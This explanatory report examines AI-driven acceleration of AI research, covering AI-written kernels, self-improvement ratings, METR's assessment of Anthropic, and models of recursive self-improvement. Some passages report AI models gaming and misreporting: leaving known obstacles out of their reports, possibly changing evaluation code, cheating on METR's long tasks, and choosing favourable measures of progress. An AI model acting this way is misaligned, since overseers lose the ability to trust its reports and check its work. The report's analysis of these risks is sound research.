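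Here c is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory. If a job would use half of each on machine A, the score is −3. If it would use 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory on machine B, the score is −5.25. The job goes to machine A, where it leaves a balance of free processor capacity and memory. According to Novikov and colleagues, this rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

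AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplied matrices during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing each matrix into blocks. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so no further speedup could have raised the total saving above that. The search took days, whereas such a task had previously taken months of engineering work.

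In a separate test, AlphaEvolve made an attention kernel 32% faster. This was harder because it had to edit code that a compiler had already optimized. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969.

Gemini wrote code that Google used to train Gemini, which creates a feedback loop. But the gain was small and happened once, so it doesn't by itself raise the rate of progress. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and the feedback as taking months.

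Other groups soon applied the approach to sparse models. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), Lange, Imajuku and Cetin at the Japanese company Sakana AI used a similar search to find a new balancing loss for mixture-of-experts models. The new loss keeps the usual penalty over the whole batch and adds a term that targets underused experts. This changes the training method itself rather than speeding up the same calculation, but the researchers tested it only on small models.

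### Faster training code and AI-written kernels

Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. In about a year, the average speed-up rose from roughly 3-fold to about 52-fold. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

This is strong evidence that the models became much better at optimizing code. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster, because the starting code was deliberately easy to improve. Engineers have already spent years improving the software for large training runs, so AlphaEvolve's 1% is probably closer to the typical gain still available from optimizing one part of it.

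Moonshot AI reports that an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization late in the model's development. The announcement gives no figures for the number of kernels involved or the time saved. The feedback loop was unusually short because the model helped speed up software for the final stages of its own development.

Kimi also describes a test in which several models had up to 24 hours each to speed up four tasks on two kinds of chip. The tasks came from K3's two forms of attention and the new connections between its layers. K3 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and much better than Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the models sometimes used small shortcuts in numerical precision, which Kimi judged acceptable. A third party tested Fable 5, but all the tasks came from Kimi's own design. The ranking is therefore less informative than the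 fact that several models could do this work without help.

K3 wrote a compiler called MiniTriton, which turns short descriptions of calculations into instructions for NVIDIA chips. The team used it to train a small language model from start to finish, and the loss stayed close to the reference curve. K3 also spent 48 hours designing a chip to run a tiny model with its own architecture. The chip, tested only in simulation, generated more than 8,700 tokens per second.

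Both projects are demonstrations that Kimi selected, and neither shows that Moonshot AI's researchers would prefer the result to their existing tools.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for self-improvement

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the card's finding that Astra is OpenAI's first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Sol does not meet it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings.

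The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could create new routes. For self-improvement, the framework sets High at a benefit equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model can therefore reach High without being able to improve itself alone. Critical requires fully automated AI research, or progress about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

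OpenAI used five tests:

- **Internal Research Debugging:** the model gets code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause.
- **KernelGen 1P:** it writes a kernel for an OpenAI chip that has to beat a reference version and give the same output.
- **NanoGPT:** it shortens the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** it improves an already trained model on a given task, with limited time and compute.
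- **MLE-Bench Revised:** it trains a model on data from a machine learning competition, and OpenAI ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

On the NanoGPT test, Astra cut training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%, according to therandomarchivist. thezvi calls the result a huge jump. Some of the gain may come from known techniques, since volunteers have competed for years to train a similar model as fast as possible and publish their code. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one.

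thezvi notes that Astra and Sol scored very close to each other on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two models can thus have similar general scores but differ widely in how well they optimize training code. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, which help with AI research tests, and broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy.

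All five tests have an answer or a score that OpenAI can check, so they measure research engineering better than research as a whole. thezvi doubts that they give a full picture on their own, but finds them good enough when combined with OpenAI's internal experience with the models.

The card also describes the risk that a model doing research might change evaluation code, introduce vulnerabilities into research software or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. Such errors can look like ordinary work, and they can affect later models if reviewers miss them. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Having to check an agent's results more carefully reduces the time it saves.

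### Choosing what to study

Kirgis and colleagues tested research with fewer instructions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and people who have already answered a question in their own way may judge a different approach harshly. Still, the result fits the laboratories' own definitions, which leave the choice of questions to people.

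Thickstun similarly told ABC News that prominent researchers had tried for years to get models to train and improve new AI systems, and had achieved minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Aguirre replied, in effect, that companies are now much closer to those leaps.

AI models' judgment about experiments is improving, though it's unclear how fast. On TasteVal, a benchmark of research judgment described by therandomarchivist, performance had recently doubled about every three months by a measure based on experimental compute, but took 14.6 months to double when measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. If the slower figure is closer to what matters in a laboratory, judgment could hold back research long after coding has become nearly free.

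### Training the successor

Agents can already do some of the training. OpenAI reported in the summer of 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had run the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a brief prompt. Post-training is everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found suitable settings, selected the chips and ran the training script. On an internal test of self-improvement, Sol scored 16.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

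The model saved an engineer time by choosing settings and starting a script, but the run succeeded largely because of methods that OpenAI's staff already had. The model was also training one smaller than itself. The self-improvement loop can continue only if a model helps produce a better one.

A-EVO Lab claims the first publicly reported autonomous post-training run at its scale, and notes that earlier public demonstrations used models of about 124 million parameters. During the run, the system flagged its measure of progress as having become misleading and changed what counted as evidence. The developers present this as a discovery rather than mere optimization, and it could well be one, since good researchers replace bad measures. But such a system could also choose a measure that makes its results look better, so outsiders would need to test the final model on a measure the system never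 controlled.

RSI Arena compared ten agents on the same task. Each received a pretrained model and a budget for experiments, and all ten turned the model into a working assistant, therandomarchivist reports. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76% of the gap between the starting model and a reference model already trained as an assistant. If the starting model scored 20 and the reference model 70, for example, closing 76% of the gap would mean a score of 58. This is an impressive amount of work to automate, but the agents were still catching up with an existing result.

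Google's leaders have said the loop is under way at the company, without giving figures. On 14 October 2026, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) and that its researchers and models were creating the next models together. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors on an earnings call that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected more of this over the next 12 months. Neither man separated AI's contribution from that of more chips and staff.

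METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic addresses that last step more directly than any count of code or tasks. It estimates that the company's recent capability growth was 1.9 times as fast as before.

### Sparse models and the cost of running agents

Sparse models could strengthen the loop by reducing the computation each agent needs. An agent may read files, write code and check results over hundreds of steps, which uses many tokens. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, the sparse model performed about as well as the dense one with a seventh of the arithmetic per token. With the same reduction, a laboratory limited only by arithmetic could run seven times as many agents.

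The saving in money is probably smaller, because of the extra memory and traffic between chips. But a laboratory that runs thousands of agents at once can at least supply the large batches that sparse models need. (Anthropic doesn't disclose whether its models are sparse, so its 30,000 agents are only an example of the scale.)

Other savings can matter as much as sparsity. At each step, an agent usually sends the model the whole session so far, most of which the model has already processed. Kimi charges $0.30 per million input tokens for text whose results it has stored, compared with $3 for new text, and reports that more than 90% of input in coding work comes from storage. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, reads an average of 100,000 tokens at each and writes 200,000 in total. With 90% of the input in storage, the session costs:

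9 × $0.30 + 1 × $3 + 0.2 × $15 = $8.70

Without storage it would cost $33. Kimi credits this partly to its new form of attention, which has nothing to do with the experts.

Prices are even less informative when companies keep their designs secret. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost. The lower cost could reflect fewer active parameters, fewer tokens per task, a different profit margin or all of these.

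Cheaper agents also help only to the extent that the cost of running agents limits research. If agents account for 10% of an experiment's cost and the experiment's own chips account for the rest, agents that cost a seventh as much reduce the total by less than 9%. The benefit is much larger for work such as debugging or editing a scaffold, where testing a change takes little compute. Ren and colleagues' self-rewriting agent, for example, completed a search for $8 with a sparse model.

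The link may also run in the other direction, because sparse models need complicated software that agents could write. A kernel for an expert layer has to group tokens by expert, handle groups of very different sizes and do arithmetic while data moves between chips. Faster kernels make a sparse model cheaper to train and run, and cheaper agents can then test more kernels. Kimi's claim about K3 is consistent with this, but the kernels in its published test were for attention and the connections between layers, not the experts. ShinkaEvolve's balancing loss is a more direct example, although its search didn't need a sparse model to write the code.

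Nobody appears to have measured the whole link between sparse models and AI-written improvements to training code. A laboratory could train a sparse and a dense model to the same coding ability, give agents based on each the same budget, and compare how much they improve a training program. It would have to count the chips used for the experiments as well as those that run the agents, since any saving on the agents could be small relative to the total cost.

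## How fast capability has grown and what accounts for it

If sparse models and AI-written code speed up AI progress, the best models should be improving faster than they used to. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon have both risen faster since 2024. The cause is harder to identify because compute, algorithms and data all improved over the same years.

### How the two measures work

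GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would fail most of the tests that challenge today's models, and today's models get nearly full marks on many of the tests that challenged GPT-4. The ECI bridges this gap through the models in between. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test connects all three. Ho and colleagues' formula is:

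expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The expected ARC-AGI scores given earlier imply a difficulty of about 145 and a steepness of about 0.2.

METR fits a similar curve to its own tasks, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty, and uses it to estimate 50% and 80% time horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR estimates of about 12 hours at 50% (range 5 to 61 hours) and about 1.5 hours at 80% for the best public models of early 2026. These models therefore fail about one in five tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

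The ECI values below come from Epoch AI. The time horizons are METR's, mostly as rounded by Understanding AI.

| Model | Date | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
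| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

(A dash means that the table gives no value, not that nobody has tested the model.)

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It fitted several curves to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. The best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both changes came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning, and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

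The best ECI score rose 17 points in about 13 months, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the pace since the spring of 2024, so the ECI doesn't show a second acceleration in 2026.

METR's original study found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Its January 2026 update found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. The table's values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 imply 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months, so the estimated doubling time depends a lot on the starting date.

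The update also added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The set still has too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Values for the second half of 2026 are therefore missing because of the test's limits, and their absence doesn't suggest that progress slowed.

Estimates for long tasks also depend on how METR scores cheating. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. If a model passes half of the 12-hour tasks and 16% of those passes are illegitimate, its real success rate is 42%. If the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape, the model's 50% time horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7.4.

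### One jump or faster growth

A single discovery can look like faster growth. If a technique worth 5 ECI points arrives when the trend is 10 points a year, that year's gain is 15 points, and progress seems 1.5 times as fast. One year of data can't distinguish a one-time jump (a level shift) from a higher growth rate unless it includes several models released after the jump.

A new architecture normally brings a one-time gain. For example, a developer can switch from dense to sparse models only once. Further gains have to come from better sparse designs, because simply adding experts brings diminishing returns. Algorithmic progress consists largely of such one-time gains, so even steady growth depends on regularly finding new ones.

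Reasoning models seem to have sped up progress, not just raised scores once. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could increase its compute much faster than total training compute. But once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, its compute can grow only about as fast as the budget does. The acceleration of 2024 could therefore fade even if the quality of research doesn't decline.

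### Compute and algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown about 5-fold a year. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. Researchers multiply the two rates to get the growth in effective compute, which is the compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same capability. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

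Researchers can estimate compute from the chips a developer used, the length of the training run or the size of the model. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to observe, so they usually estimate how much capability the extra compute should have added and attribute the rest to algorithms.

A simplified example shows why the estimates vary so widely. Suppose the best ECI score rises 15 points a year and compute grows 5-fold. If ten times the compute alone adds 13 points, 5-fold growth explains about 9 of the 15, and the remaining 6 correspond to a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency. If ten times the compute adds only 9 points, compute growth explains about 6, and the remaining 9 correspond to a 9-fold gain. The effect of extra compute is hard to determine from past models because newer models usually had both more compute and better methods.

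The residual also includes the effect of everything researchers didn't count as training compute. Better training text, training that targets the benchmarks, and letting the model write longer answers all raise it. Longer answers also take more compute each time someone uses the model.

Another way to measure progress is to track what it takes to reach a fixed result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The figure could be too high, because faster chips also reduce training time. It could also be too low for current models, because GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards and some methods help large models more than small ones.

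In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Using other papers, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another 10-fold, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

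Experiments with models of several sizes showed that the advantage of transformers over older recurrent networks grew with compute. Extrapolating this advantage to large models brought the total gain to 6,930-fold. Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers, and the rest came from sparse experts and all other innovations.

This result makes the split between compute and algorithms less clear than the multiplication suggests. If a better algorithm helps only large models, developers must also buy more compute to benefit from it. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing would also lose some of its algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

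### The share of sparse experts

The following illustration shows how much a sparse design might contribute. Suppose compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, and that mixture-of-experts models provide a one-off 3-fold gain spread evenly over three years. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be compared as logarithms:

(ln 3 / 3) / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 0.37 / 2.71 ≈ 14%

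Sparse experts would then account for about a seventh of the growth in effective compute during those three years, and a third of the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Once the gain ran out, growth in effective compute would slow from 15-fold to about 10-fold a year, unless other discoveries produced similar gains.

The share depends on the assumptions. With a 7-fold gain, which Tian and colleagues measured in their largest comparison, it would be 24% over the same three years. With the 3-fold gain and 10-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, it would be 9%.

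Sparse experts may provide more than a one-time gain, though. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the compute that sparse experts save rises by about 26% for every tenfold increase in the training budget. If this continued while compute grew 5-fold a year, the advantage over dense models would rise by about 18% a year with no new discovery. This lasting contribution makes up only about 6% of total growth in the illustration, and because it stays roughly the same each year, it doesn't make growth keep accelerating.

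### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public data can't show whether research inside a laboratory has sped up, because the latest models are unreleased and companies keep their training compute secret. METR's staff therefore worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

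METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could see data including test scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, compute, staff numbers and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

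METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment is that progress on well-specified tasks has been around twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

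The case for faster growth depends heavily on unreleased models. thezvi points out that, from public models alone, one can still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the growth rate otherwise stayed the same. METR's data included three newer models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7 in Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.9, which is evidence for faster growth rather than a single jump. But three more models from one company are too few to show how long the faster growth will last.

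The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The estimate also depends on the baseline, since the recent rate of progress is divided by the old one. If Anthropic's models gained 19 points in the past year, the acceleration is 1.9-fold if the old rate was 10 points a year, but 1.6-fold if it was 12.

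### Why METR ruled out compute

Compute could explain faster progress only if compute itself had started to grow faster. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

METR's staff had considered a large acceleration unlikely. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation published by uncutnews.ch, they reasoned that progress depends on growing compute and that other research inputs have diminishing returns, so a marked acceleration would require remarkable growth in those other inputs.

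Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which grew 15-fold a year before October 2025. For capability to grow 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 15^1.9, or about 170, a year. If compute still provided a factor of 5, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 34-fold a year instead of 3-fold. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, it would have to grow only about 9-fold. Neither figure measures Anthropic's efficiency, but the 34-fold figure is high enough to suggest that some of the 1.9 may come from progress that AECI captures especially well.

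AECI consists of tasks that a program or another model can grade, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. If Anthropic has become much better at training for them, AECI could accelerate more than the company's progress on work without clear instructions or answers. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high. It also gives reasons the estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further recently and that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

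### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, and says the number is very uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The direct evidence on AI's share is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, the estimate with Claude Mythos 5 was half that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, since employees answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's rate of progress. METR (2026) had already criticized the use of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report, partly because the sample was small and people judge such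 effects poorly.

A 12-fold gain for individuals would be compatible with a doubling overall, because by Amdahl's law, making 55% of the research process 12 times faster makes the whole process twice as fast. Even so, the employees' estimates may be far too high, as the developers' estimates were in METR's 2025 trial.

AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. METR's interviewees said this help accounted for most of the speed-up, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important stages of training.

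Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. METR's independence and access still make its estimate more credible than a company's claim about itself, but readers have to trust METR's judgment, particularly on the 80% figure.

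### Comparing METR's result with others

As of September 2026, Anthropic had reported no sustained two-fold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. This is consistent with METR's figure of 1.9, which measures the whole acceleration, whatever its cause. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its contribution alone would have made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast.

METR also had data on models that finished training later, and "sustained" means the acceleration must last for some time. Anthropic's estimates had also been rising. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in the document on Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

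The remaining disagreement is about thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two careful assessments can easily reach opposite answers when the best estimate is close to a threshold and the error range extends well past that threshold on both sides.

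The writer Ramez Naam doubted in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion was under way, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Those tasks measure what OpenAI's models can do, while METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models improve. Both findings can be correct, because an assistant that writes code can speed up progress by helping researchers finish experiments sooner, even if it still can't complete a difficult research task alone. Naam's point is a better objection to the claim that AI can already replace researchers than to METR's claim that it helps them.

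Epoch AI's index, which shows a steady trend in 2026, is a more direct challenge because it also measures growth in capability. But the two indexes contain different tests. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Epoch AI also follows the best model from any developer, so a company that is behind can accelerate without changing the trend at the top. It also scores mostly public models, which come out later than the ones METR saw.

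The faster growth at Anthropic is probably real, but it may be concentrated in work that is easiest to train and test. This includes software engineering, which matters most for building the next model. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

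## When self-improvement would sustain its own acceleration

Progress at Anthropic could be nearly twice as fast as before and still depend on the company adding people and chips every year. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if the company added neither.

### Four meanings of self-improvement

Companies use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for quite different things. According to ABC News, some apply it to any feedback from AI into better models, and others only to AI that improves itself fully autonomously. To avoid this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues separate four notions:

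- **Feedback loop:** a system's output today becomes an input to the same system tomorrow. Most technologies have such loops. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones.
- **Full automation of AI research:** AI could make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people, because of regulation or because they are slow to change.
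- **Self-sustaining acceleration:** AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capability, without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs.
- **Intelligence explosion:** capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Only an equation can do this, since physical limits would intervene first.

Many writers use "intelligence explosion" more loosely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it to mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

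Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the automated researchers may use up good ideas faster than their numbers grow. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

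1. People will build a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine could design a better one than people can.
3. The better machine could design a still better one, and so on.
4. Each improvement takes less time than the one before.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but premises 1 to 3 imply only a series of better machines. Diminishing returns are an objection to premise 4. If the easiest improvements come first, each later one takes more work, and even a better designer may need longer to finish it.

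Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each new machine works twice as fast as the one before. If each improvement takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. If each takes only 1.5 times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. In that case, the intervals shrink so quickly that any number of improvements would fit into four years.

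### The model in three steps

Cunningham and colleagues turn this race between better researchers and harder problems into a model. It starts with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves. R is research effort, λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, a research team of constant size keeps improving the algorithms, but each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last. To sustain a steady growth rate, the developer has to keep expanding the team. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have also found that steady growth requires ever more research.

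In the next step, training compute stays fixed, so capability can rise only through better algorithms, which increase effective compute.

Greater capability then increases research effort, which completes the feedback loop, because AI systems contribute to that effort along with people and the chips that run experiments.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of three elasticities exceeds one:

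(return to research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort) > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles. The product of this return and the elasticity of research effort with respect to efficiency is the percentage by which research effort rises after a 1% increase has gone once around the loop. If that percentage is 0.5%, each round adds less than the last and the effect dies out, whereas at 1.5% each round adds more. The elasticities can change along the way, so an acceleration may later stop.

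### Putting numbers into the condition

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, and so did research effort, measured by staff and experimental compute. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

For the effect of efficiency on capability, they use 6.5, from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this estimate, doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 ECI points. The remaining elasticity, e, is how much one more ECI point raises research effort. The condition becomes:

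1 × 6.5 × e > 1

So e has to exceed 0.15, meaning each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, which requires an increase of roughly 15% to 17% per point, depending on whether the increases compound.

There is little evidence on e, but the paper makes a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A 4-fold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly 12-fold gain.

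Even 9% is probably too high, because the 4-fold figure comes from engineers judging their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which works out to only 2% to 4% per point. Labor is also just one input to research. If it makes up a third of research spending and the other two thirds don't change, a 4-fold increase in labor raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

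The threshold is uncertain too. Some estimates put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at 10-fold a year, which would raise the return to research to 2.1. If the elasticity stayed at 6.5, the threshold would then fall to about 7%, below the 9% from the staff survey. But faster algorithmic progress would also mean that each past doubling of effective compute added fewer ECI points. If training compute grew 5-fold a year and the ECI rose 16 points, the elasticity would be about 4.1 and the threshold about 12%, so the loop would still fall short, though by a smaller margin.

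The value of each point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic test of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. An average over 16 points may not show such a rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four raised it by about 19%, which is above the threshold.

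Spending on AI labor provides another way to estimate e. Older estimates suggest that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. Under the model's assumptions, running those copies would then have to take up at least half of all research spending for the loop to sustain itself. Nobody has published the actual share for any laboratory.

### What faster progress at Anthropic changes

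METR published its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic seven weeks after the date on Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The estimate makes a higher value of e more plausible, especially because METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Chan and colleagues had written in September that productivity gains had not reached the threshold but were probably approaching it with newer systems.

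A loop below the threshold can also make progress much faster, so METR's result doesn't show that the loop has crossed it. At 9% per ECI point, the product of the elasticities is about 0.56. An initial gain of 1 then leads to a further 0.56, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of 2.3. The loop could therefore more than double the long-run growth of efficiency, but it would still depend on outside inputs, such as chips and staff, to keep going. Anthropic's supply of both kept growing throughout the period METR studied.

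A better test would measure how much one extra ECI point raised research effort with the same people and chips. The nearest evidence is the informal polls in which Anthropic's employees doubled their estimate of their own productivity gain within a few months. That doubling would exceed the threshold if the newer model was less than about 4.5 points ahead, but the polls are very weak evidence.

### When AI does all the research

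If AI did all AI research, doubling efficiency could double the number of automated researchers. The last two elasticities would then multiply to 1, and progress would accelerate if the return to research exceeded 1. The rough calibration puts that return at exactly 1, so even with full automation, it would be unclear whether progress would accelerate.

Published estimates of this return fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Using the average of three estimates from different AI fields (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

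This calculation assumes that the return stays the same and that no other input runs short. The estimated return may also be too high. Research effort and training compute grew together in the past, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that needed more compute. Chan and colleagues also mention reasons the estimates could be too low. For example, most leave out improvements made after pretraining.

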